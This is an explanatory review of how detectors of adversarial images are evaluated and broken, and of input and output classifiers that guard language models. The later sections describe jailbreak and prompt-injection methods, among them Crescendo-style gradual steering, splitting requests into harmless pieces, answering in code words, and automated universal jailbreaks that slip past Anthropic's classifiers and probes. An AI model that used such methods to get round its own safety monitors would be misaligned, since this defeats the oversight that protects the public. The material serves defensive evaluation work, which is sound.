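Adding randomness can make a test misleading in a similar way, because a gradient calculated from one random run may not help the attacker in the next. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. A standard attack left one version with 35% accuracy. Averaging gradients from 40 random runs at each step reduced that to 15%.

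### AutoAttack

Many failed attacks come from badly chosen settings. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to run without tuning, combines four attacks.

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of 2ε and halves them when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when progress has stalled. It then restarts from the best point so far.
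- **Auto-PGD with a logit ratio** uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- **Square** changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses 5,000 queries and no gradients.

In its basic form, the logit ratio is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 20, 5 and 2, with the first class correct, it equals −15/18, or about −0.83. Multiplying all three by 10 gives the same value, so large logits cannot hide the gradient as they do with cross-entropy.

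Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. AutoAttack's component attacks often gave different results on the same model. One CIFAR-10 model had 89% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under the logit-ratio attack. On k-Winners-Take-All, the gradient-free Square attack reduced accuracy to 20%, while the best gradient attack reduced it to 32%.

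AutoAttack's combined result for k-Winners-Take-All was 18.5%, well above the 0.16% that Tramèr and colleagues reached with an attack designed for that defence. A high AutoAttack score therefore shows only that its four attacks failed, although a low score does show that the model is weak.

Testers also can't apply AutoAttack directly to a detector, because the attack counts a changed label as a success even if the detector would reject the image. They can instead use its outputs as starting points and refine them with the joint objective.

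### Thirteen defences in 2020

By 2020, most developers were testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, nearly all of which had already been tested this way. They got round all thirteen and reduced accuracy to well below what the developers had reported. They offered their code or examples to the developers of each defence, and the developers of twelve confirmed the results.

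The attacks used techniques that were already well known. The original tests had mostly failed because developers copied an attack from an earlier paper or built one too complicated to work. The detector in *A New Defense against Adversarial Images* (2019), for example, checks that the model's answer stays stable under random noise and that an attack can change the answer within a few steps. Clean images usually meet both conditions. An adversarial example close to the decision boundary fails the first, and one that the model classifies very confidently fails the second.

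The developers' own adaptive attack summed four loss terms with little to balance them. Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler method. They made an adversarial example that the classifier misclassified with very high confidence, then ran a binary search along the straight line between it and the original image. If a point was stable under noise but too far from the decision boundary, they moved towards the original, and if it was close enough but unstable, they moved back towards the adversarial example. The search usually found a point that was both stable and close enough to the boundary. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the detector caught none of the examples.

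Tramèr and colleagues concluded that developers should design attacks for each defence and keep them as simple as possible. They also pointed out that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, so passing an earlier adaptive attack is only a basic check.

### Signs that an attack has failed

A low bypass rate can mean that the detector works or that the attack is faulty. Several patterns in the results suggest a faulty attack.

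| Sign | Where it occurred | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Some accuracy survives an unreasonably large budget | A generative classifier at 25/255 on CIFAR-10 | Several loss terms and heavy randomness |
| An attack without gradients does better than one with them | k-Winners-Take-All | Masked gradients |
| Two similar losses give very different results | The detector with two conditions: 8.5% success with one loss and 32% with another | The attack code left out the sign step of projected gradient descent |
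| The loss jumps up and down during the attack | k-Winners-Take-All | Gradients that hold only in a tiny region |
| An adaptive attack does worse than a plain one | ME-Net | An attack badly matched to the defence |

The last sign also appeared in the GeoDetect results, where one score's AUC rose once the attacker knew about the detector.

Another check is to give the attack more computation. If doubling the number of steps greatly reduces robust accuracy, the first attack stopped too early. For asymmetrical adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the steps to 200 and used ten random starts, which lowered robust accuracy by only about one more percentage point. They took this small drop, and the simplicity of their attack, as evidence that their estimate was close to the true value, but it doesn't rule out a better attack.

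### A verifier trained on adaptive attacks

Using adaptive attacks in training as well as testing can improve a detector, as *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) shows. The method keeps the original classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier, which also assigns a probability to every class. The detector's score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the class the classifier predicts. If the classifier predicts "truck" and the verifier assigns "truck" a probability of 0.03, the score is 0.97.

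The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. For each training image with correct label y, the program picks a wrong class r and takes seven steps of projected gradient descent to find an altered image u that minimises

L(f(u), r) − L(g(u), y) + 0.05 × G(u, r).

Here f is the classifier, g is the verifier and L is cross-entropy. The first term pushes the classifier's output toward r, and the second pushes the verifier's output away from the correct label. G measures how far the classifier's internal values for u differ from those of real members of class r. It compares a "signature" of up to 256 internal values per class, chosen to best separate real members from adversarial examples aimed at that class. The verifier is then trained to give u its correct label while staying close to the classifier's output on clean images. The system uses signatures only during training.

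The tests used CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of street numbers), and STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes). Vashagh and Razavi-Far repeated the main experiments with three random seeds. They reserved 15% of the training images to set a separate threshold for each class. These thresholds gave average false-positive rates of 5.1% to 5.6% on test images.

For each evaluation, Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept 1,000 adversarial examples that made the classifier choose a preselected wrong class, and checked that every one was within the budget. The bypass rate covers only these examples, so it excludes failed attacks on the classifier. Excluding them makes little difference because at least 96% of attacks succeeded. They also tested four simpler detectors, with a separate attack aimed at each detector's score. The table shows average bypass rates for an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

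| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Logistic regression on internal values | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance (simplified) | 100.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Confidence | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

The simpler detectors did worse than guessing. The confidence score had an AUC of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.79 for the verifier. But the verifier still accepted more than half of the successful attacks. At the stricter false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only 22% of them on CIFAR-10, 25% on SVHN and 29% on STL-10.

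Real attackers may succeed more often than the table suggests, because each attack had to produce one preselected wrong class. An attacker who only wants a mistake can try all nine wrong classes and use whichever works. Two further L-infinity attacks, Auto-PGD and a refinement of AutoAttack's outputs, changed the verifier's bypass rates by less than one point. But all three attacks relied on gradients in their final stage, so their similar results are weaker evidence than they seem. A final search without gradients would have been a better check for gradient masking.

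Changing the distance measure had a much larger effect. Under an L2 attack with a budget of 3.0, the bypass rate was 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, but 37.6% on STL-10. The verifier had trained only on L-infinity changes, which probably explains part of the failure. Image size may explain much of the difference between datasets. Spread evenly, an L2 change of 3.0 amounts to about 14/255 per value in a 32 × 32 colour image, well above the budget used in training. An STL-10 image is 96 × 96, so at full size the same budget allows only about 5/255 per value. The STL-10 result therefore doesn't show that the verifier resists L2 attacks in general.

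Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed parts of the method in turn to find out which mattered. On CIFAR-10, removing the adaptive training raised the bypass rate from 53.8% to 99.8%, about the same as for the simpler detectors. They don't report the spread across seeds for this comparison, and 53.8% is below the three-seed average of 57.2%, but a 46-point increase is far too large to be ordinary variation between seeds.

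Without adaptive training, the verifier is trained on clean images and the classifier's predictions. It probably makes nearly the same mistakes as the classifier, so an image that fools the classifier also fools the verifier. A second network therefore adds little protection until it is trained to resist attacks. With adaptive training, the verifier is in effect a robust classifier used as a detector, which fits the theorem in the next section linking detection to robust classification. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 86%, close to that of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 described earlier. The advantage of the design is that the system still uses the predictions of the original classifier, which was 93% accurate.

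Setting the signatures' weight to zero improved detection, lowering the bypass rate from 57.2% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.4% to 53.2% on SVHN. The signatures did make the verifier more accurate on clean images, mainly on CIFAR-10, but a team that cares most about catching attacks would do better to leave them out.

### Automating the tests

Designing an attack for each detector takes expert time, so researchers have tried to automate more of the work. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes AutoAE, a program that searches for combinations of attacks that succeed often and take few steps, instead of using AutoAttack's fixed four. But it builds these combinations from the attacks in AutoAttack, so it cannot create a new loss for a detector with unusual rules.

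A language model that writes code could in principle design an attack on a specific defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether language models can read published image defences and write attacks that break them. Its developers chose this task partly because a program can easily verify success by running the defended model on the altered images and calculating its accuracy. They considered the task hard but not intractable for the models of early 2025.

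Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could test every defence comprehensively. An agent that designs a new attack for each defence is closer to their method than a fixed set of attacks. Valid examples that bypass a detector are as convincing from an agent as from a human tester. If the agent finds none, someone still has to check its attack for the signs of technical failure.

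## Judging whether a claimed detection rate is believable

Adaptive attacks take time to design, and a weak one can make a poor detector look good. Readers can often spot an exaggerated claim without running an attack, by working out how accurate a classifier could be built from the detector if the claim were true. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size ε can build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. This classifier is far too slow to run, but readers can compare the accuracy it would have with that of the best real classifiers.

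### Turning a detector into a classifier

Let f be a classifier with a detector attached, so that it returns either a class or a rejection. It is robust on a clean input x with correct label y if it meets two conditions.

- It accepts x and gives it the label y.
- For every input within distance ε of x, it either returns y or rejects.

The first condition excludes a detector that rejects everything. The share of test inputs that meet both conditions is the robust accuracy with detection.

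The new classifier, g, always answers. Given an input u, which an attacker may have altered, it takes three steps.

1. Run f on u. If f accepts u, return its label.
2. If f rejects u, search all points within ε/2 of u for one that f accepts, and return the label of that point.
3. If there is no such point, return a random class.

Suppose f is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to produce u. Then g provably labels u correctly.

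1. **There is a point to find.** The original x lies within ε/2 of u, and f accepts it.
2. **Every point g can use is close to x.** If v lies within ε/2 of u, then d(x, v) ≤ d(x, u) + d(u, v) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.
3. **The label is right.** Within ε of x, f gives every point it accepts the label y, so g returns y whichever accepted point it finds.

Therefore, g's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as f's robust accuracy with detection at ε. On clean inputs, g is at least as accurate as f because it copies every label that f gives.

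Suppose a detector has an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and an attacker with a budget of 4/255 raises a pixel's brightness from 100 to 104 out of 255. The search covers values within 4 levels of 104, from 100 to 108. This range includes the original value and extends at most 8 levels from it. A narrower search might miss the original, and a wider one could reach points where the detector's guarantee doesn't hold.

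Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, a receiver can detect up to two errors in a group but correct only one. The receiver corrects 010 by choosing the nearest valid group, 000.

The search makes g impractical. A small colour image has 3,072 values, and each can take up to nine brightness levels within 4/255 of its current one, which gives about 10^2,931 images to try. Gradient descent would be faster, but it could miss the accepted points, so the proof would no longer hold.

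### Carrying the error rates through

Few papers report robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr estimates it from more common figures. A test image counts as a failure if the classifier mislabels the clean version, the detector rejects the clean version, or an adversarial version gets past the detector. Adding the three rates gives

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (clean error + false-positive rate + false-negative rate).

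The false-negative rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector accepts, which equals 1 minus the true-positive rate. All three figures must refer to the same threshold.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector catches 96% of attacks with a budget of 8/255 and rejects 2% of clean images, and its classifier mislabels 4% of clean images. The failures add up to at most 4% + 2% + 4% = 10%, so the claimed robust accuracy with detection is at least 90%. The theorem then implies that g would have a robust accuracy of at least 90% at 4/255. At the time, the best classifier trained without extra data scored about 79%, so the detector's developers would in effect be claiming a major advance in classification.

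The sum may count an image twice, for example if the classifier mislabels it and the detector also rejects it, so the real claim may be even stronger than the estimate. The calculation needs the error rates at a particular threshold, which an AUC alone doesn't give.

### Checking a published claim

The comparison should use the same images, the same distance metric and half the detector's perturbation budget. It should also use classifiers trained on similar data, because g, the classifier built from the detector, needs no training data beyond what the detector used.

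Tramèr applied the check to a 2021 detector by Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues, who had tested it against adaptive attacks. On CIFAR-10, against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 4, the detector missed at most 19% of attacks at a false-positive rate of at most 20%, and clean accuracy was 95%. The implied robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2 is 100% − 19% − 20% − 5% = 56%, compared with 10% for the best known classifier. The gap suggests that the adaptive attack was too weak.

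The same detector's results on handwritten digits were even less plausible. Its developers claimed at least 74% with an L2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can often replace a 3 with a genuine 7, which a detector should not reject.

By contrast, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier easily passes this check. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its bypass rate was 57%, its false-positive rate was about 5%, and the classifier's clean error was 7%. Together, these figures imply a robust accuracy of only about 31% at 4/255, much lower than an ordinary adversarially trained network achieves.

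The comparison figure changes as classifiers improve. The ImageNet record for robust accuracy is now 62% at a perturbation size of 4/255, so a detector's developers would need unusually strong evidence to claim a higher rate at 8/255.

### Fourteen published detectors

The final version of *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) covers 14 detectors. The claimed detection rates for 12 of them implied a classifier better than any known at the time. In the 2021 workshop version, this was true of 11 out of 13. The table shows six of the 14 detectors, all based on methods described earlier.

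| Detector | Images and detector's budget | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (2018) | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance (2018) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing (2018) | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Kernel density and dropout (2017) | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
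| Generative classifier (2019) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| The Odds Are Odd (2019) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Some of the 12 cases are more suspicious than others. For nine detectors, the claim exceeded the best classifier's performance by more than 10 percentage points. For the other three, it did so by seven points or less, a gap that a modest improvement in classifiers could close.

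Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, but Tramèr treated their results as estimates of performance against the strongest attack. The check therefore shows that the claimed detection rate is unlikely to hold against attackers in general, and Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed several of these detectors. A developer who claims only to catch one named attack may still be right.

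Passing the check doesn't prove a claim either. The Odds Are Odd passed, with 66% against 79%, yet it caught none of the examples in the strongest adaptive attack described in the previous section.

### From a classifier back to a detector

The converse of the theorem also holds. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, engineers can build a detector that rejects an input if any point within ε/2 of it has a different label. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε to u. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier labels it correctly. It is also within ε/2 of u, so if the detector accepts u, then u has the same correct label.

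This detector rejects many clean inputs, because its accuracy on them is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy. The record CIFAR-10 classifier has 75% robust accuracy at 8/255, so a detector built from it for 16/255 would reject or mislabel about a quarter of clean images. The detector would also need another slow search. A classifier with certificates offers a faster approximation, which accepts an input only if the certified radius is at least ε/2 and therefore also rejects safe inputs that it cannot certify.

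Published certified defences fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, while a certified detector had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. Tramèr takes this as further evidence that, with current techniques, detectors can handle about twice the budget that classifiers can at similar robust accuracy. But this is only two pairs of results, and he notes that slow computation can clearly help with certificates, since a program could in principle check every point.

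### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not rule out a fast detector that is robust at a given perturbation budget, even if nobody has a fast classifier that is robust at half that budget. The classifier that the theorem implies is slow, and slow classifiers might be more robust than any that researchers can run.

Tramèr doubts that extra computation would help much. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the main limit seems to be generalising to new images. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness on one artificial task requires more data, no matter how much computation is available. Other researchers have constructed artificial tasks where robustness does require slow computation, so the question remains open. A claim that fails the check is therefore doubtful, but the theorem doesn't disprove it.

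The proof also requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, which its second step uses. The size of a sticker, measured as the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't satisfy it. Putting a 400-pixel sticker in one corner of a photograph and another in the opposite corner takes two changes of size 400, but no single 800-pixel sticker has the same effect. Tramèr lists such patches as an open problem.

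Finally, the proof assumes that the detector's answer depends only on the input being checked, so it doesn't cover detectors that also use past queries or test whole batches.

### Guarantees when a classifier may abstain

Seeing a whole batch of inputs allows a different kind of guarantee. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies a classifier that may abstain from labeling some inputs. The attacker has no perturbation budget and can replace test inputs with anything. The guarantee relies on several assumptions.

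- The learner has n labelled training examples and sees n unlabelled test inputs together before answering.
- Each input has one of two labels, and the correct labelling rule is the same in training and testing.
- That rule belongs to a known class of functions with limited VC dimension. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane, it is 3.
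- A program can find the function in the class that makes the fewest errors on any given data.

The learner needs the whole batch because an attacker who finds one mistake can submit it repeatedly. A cluster of copies is suspicious even if each one looks ordinary, and the algorithm, Rejectron, uses that fact.

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another function in the class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on a large share of the test inputs not yet rejected.
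3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat until no function disagrees on more than a chosen share, r, of the test batch.

The correct labelling rule is always one of the candidates in the second step, because it agrees with h on the training data. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction r of the batch, the correct rule would disagree with h on those inputs and Rejectron would continue. Each round rejects more than a fraction r of the batch, so Rejectron runs for fewer than 1/r rounds. It never rejects a training example, so it seldom rejects new clean inputs of the same kind.

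With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron wrongly labels at most a share r of the test batch and would reject at most a share r of the original inputs before the attacker changed them, where

r = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 1%, r is about 6%. With a million examples in each set, r falls to 2%. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no learner can do much better in general, because the combined rate of errors and rejections can shrink only in proportion to √(d/n).

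The limit on rejections applies only to clean inputs. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that a low rejection rate on the test inputs is impossible in general because those inputs may be nothing like the training data. If the attacker replaces 30% of the batch, Rejectron may have to reject all of that 30%.

This result doesn't conflict with Tramèr's, because Goldwasser and colleagues let the learner see the whole batch and restrict the labelling rules. These assumptions limit its practical use. A car cannot wait for thousands of frames before reading a sign, although Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a service could run such a check daily and send rejected images for inspection. A large neural network can also have a VC dimension in the millions. With d and n both at one million, r is well above 1, so the result guarantees nothing.

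### Later work on abstention

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested a neural-network version of Rejectron on CIFAR-10 against adaptive attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255. Robust accuracy was 14.5% at a setting that effectively never rejected anything, and close to zero at the other settings.

One proposed method combines a test batch with Tramèr's reverse construction. It trains adversarially on the labelled examples and the unlabelled test inputs, then rejects any input for which projected gradient descent finds a different label nearby. Its robust accuracy with detection was 73.9%. Rejection contributed much more than training on the test inputs, as the figure fell to 51.6% without rejection but only to 72.5% without that training.

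Palumbo and colleagues point out that 73.9% passes Tramèr's check because it is below 79%. But the 79% came from the best model available, while they used a small network, ResNet-20. The larger adversarially trained ResNet-18 described earlier scored only 69% at 4/255, so their attack may have missed some failures. They also give figures of 63% and 46% in separate comparisons for an adversarially trained model with rejection alone, which makes the benefit of their method harder to judge.

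Other researchers have looked for faster algorithms that need no perturbation budget, and have made progress mainly on simple classes such as halfspaces, where a flat boundary separates the two labels. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives an algorithm for Gaussian training data. Its running time grows roughly as a power of k^log(1/r), where k is the number of features and r is the permitted error rate, so it is slow when r is small. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) allows any distribution of training data, but its learner must also make queries.

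Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, found a fast conversion between detecting attacks and answering correctly despite them, with no limit on how far the attacker may change an input. They start with a procedure that either answers correctly or raises a flag, and build a detector that flags an input if the procedure flags it or gives a different label from the original model. Each input has only one correct label, so if the two labels differ, at least one is wrong.

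Converting a detector into a procedure is easy because the procedure may also raise a flag, so it just returns the model's answer together with the detector's flag. Unlike Tramèr's slow construction, this conversion doesn't produce a classifier that always answers.

The link fails when an input has many correct outputs. Two good summaries of the same article usually differ, so a detector that flagged every disagreement would reject almost everything. Gluch and Goldwasser assumed that certain advanced cryptographic tools exist, including encryption that allows computation on encrypted data and very short proofs that reveal only that a statement is true. They used these tools to construct a task with many correct outputs in which a system can answer correctly despite attacks, but no efficient detector can reliably identify the inputs that make the original model fail.

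## Screening inputs to language models

Most of the detectors described so far look for a small change to an image. Text has no agreed measure of a small change, and an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt as long as it still conveys the request to the language model. The next section covers formal proofs about text, which have dealt mostly with small classifiers.

Harmful content can also build up over a conversation. Business Standard's *Explained* describes Crescendo, a technique Microsoft identified that uses a series of harmless-looking questions to gradually steer a model towards content it would normally refuse to produce. A filter that scores each message alone can miss this, much as an image detector that keeps no query history misses an attacker's repeated queries in search of an adversarial example.

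Language models receive their instructions and the material they work on as a single stream of text. If an email contains the sentence "forward the latest invoice to this address", the words alone don't show whether the model should summarise the sentence or obey it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules, for example by explaining how to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. This attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page, and the model treats them as the user's commands, as Heaton (2026) explains in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*.

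A filter can often recognise a jailbreak by its subject, because the attacker wants a prohibited answer. A prompt injection that tells the model to forward an invoice contains nothing prohibited, and the same instruction would be fine if the user had typed it. To catch it, a filter has to track where each piece of text came from and check whether the user's request calls for that action. Good results against jailbreaks are therefore weak evidence that a filter can detect prompt injections.

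### Filters for improbable text

Some automated attacks add a string of odd characters and word fragments that no person would write. A language model can help to detect such strings because it assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one score for a text of n tokens:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token_i | earlier tokens)).

A prompt's perplexity is 20 if every token has a probability of 1/20, and 5,000 if every token has a probability of 1/5,000. The filter rejects prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold that engineers set using ordinary prompts.

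A long prompt can hide a short adversarial string from a perplexity filter. Suppose 180 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1/20, come before 20 strange ones, each with a probability of 1/5,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 35. Engineers can score short stretches of the prompt separately and use the highest score.

Perplexity measures how unusual a text is, not how harmful, so computer code, rare languages and lists of part numbers may all score high. Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas tested perplexity against machine-made strings in 2023 and found that false positives were a serious problem for a plain threshold. The filter also misses attacks written in fluent English, because they score like ordinary text.

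### Classifiers trained on written rules

Trained classifiers can screen text for harmful meaning. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, are based on a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may help with, such as college chemistry homework, and what it may not, such as making certain chemical weapons. Language models generate synthetic training examples from these rules, and the developers use them to train smaller language models to tell permitted content from prohibited content. In the first version, one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the reply without access to the prompt.

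According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. In a bug bounty programme, which paid people to break the system, participants found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a subject area. Universal jailbreaks matter more than single lapses because, as the talk *State of Jailbreaks* points out, they help users through harmful processes that take many interactions with the model.

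In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic describe two weaknesses they found in further tests. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in code words that a classifier reading only the reply could not interpret.

### Reading the whole exchange

The successor uses an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the reply together. It checks the prompt first, then the reply in batches of tokens as the model generates it. A code word that looks harmless in the reply is easier to recognise beside the prompt that introduced it. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the two separate classifiers because it used a larger model to read the replies.

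To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues screened every exchange with a lighter classifier and passed about 10% of exchanges to a stronger one. The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second, so the average compute per exchange was roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of that needed to run the stronger one on everything. The first stage can also tolerate many false positives, because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

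### Probes on internal activations

The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple formula that reads the protected model's own internal values, or activations. For each token t, the probe calculates

p_t = σ(w · a_t + b),

where a_t is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w and b are learned numbers, and σ turns the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized open model, compared with 8 billion for a separate small classifier.

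Training a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token as it arrives. A harmful exchange may open with ordinary sentences. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this.

1. **Smoothing.** They averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens during training, so one odd word cannot condemn an exchange. In operation, the probe uses a running average that favours recent tokens.
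2. **Weighting.** They gave position t a weight of exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_j) in the training loss, where z_t is the smoothed score.

Suppose a harmful exchange has smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions. Their weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so training hardly penalises the probe for treating the first two positions as harmless. In a harmless exchange with the same scores, the false alarm at the third position would carry nearly all the weight, which suits a system where one alarm stops the reply.

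On about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which red-teamers tried to get information on weapons, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. A classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, missed slightly fewer. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. But Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for the combination on the test data, which slightly inflates its result. The test also didn't include attackers who adapted their attacks to the probe.

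Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's output. That may be true for an outside user who cannot see the activations, but it isn't true in general. Carlini and Wagner, given full access, bypassed image detectors that read internal values.

### The production system

The complete system screens an exchange in four steps.

1. The probe scores each token while the protected model reads the prompt and writes its reply.
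2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two raw scores as z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.
4. If the combined score passes a second threshold, the system refuses. Otherwise the reply continues.

For example, a probe score of 1.0 and a classifier score of −2.0 give a combined score of −0.35. If the second threshold were 0, the input would pass because the stronger classifier's negative score outweighed the probe's positive score.

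Cunningham and colleagues tried the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05%, which amounts to 500 refusals per million exchanges. The table compares the computation used by the four designs, with separate classifiers set at 100.

| Design | Protected model | Computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk attacks found | Red-team queries |
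|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system uses 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive design, and about 29 times less than separate classifiers. The new architecture accounts for only part of this reduction, because the updated stronger classifier already needed just a third as much compute as the exchange classifier it replaced.

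Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% didn't come from the new architecture, since Anthropic's later version of the old design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Anthropic's summary describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, including any that should have been refused.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026 with stricter filters, initially treated the question "What is protein?" as suspicious, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

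### What the red-teamers achieved

Anthropic developed the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and also ran the evaluation. It gave participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and offered up to $35,000 for a method of getting the system to answer them. Language models graded each answer against a list of key details. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic called an attack high-risk if it succeeded on more than five questions.

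In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, participants found one high-risk attack on the final system. The attack took 30 hours to develop. Nobody found a method that made the system answer all eight questions at the required level, so the high-risk attack must have worked on six or seven. Attacks that worked on five or fewer aren't counted as high-risk, so the system may have given other harmful answers.

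Finding one high-risk attack is too little evidence for a precise comparison. If the final system had been as weak as the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 such attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The difference between the final system and the two classifiers in sequence could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also changed the protected model, half the questions and the rewards between some of the tests.

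No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak against an earlier design, which used two classifiers in sequence, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A similar effort might succeed against the final system.

### Independent tests in 2026

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated many published filters for jailbreaks and prompt injection, just as earlier adaptive attacks had defeated detectors of adversarial images. The UK government reports that when its AI Security Institute independently tested deployed models, the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but that every system tested remained vulnerable.

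In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested this technique and 27 others on Claude models. The technique evaded the classifiers almost completely and barely affected the quality of the answers. The absence of a universal jailbreak in the bounty programme therefore does not guarantee protection against automated attacks.

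Zhu and colleagues also found that jailbreaks can leave a model's capabilities mostly intact. Across the 28 jailbreaks, the average loss in capability was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier attacks often made the model less capable, which had made jailbreaks seem less serious. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on such losses when arguing that a model is safe.

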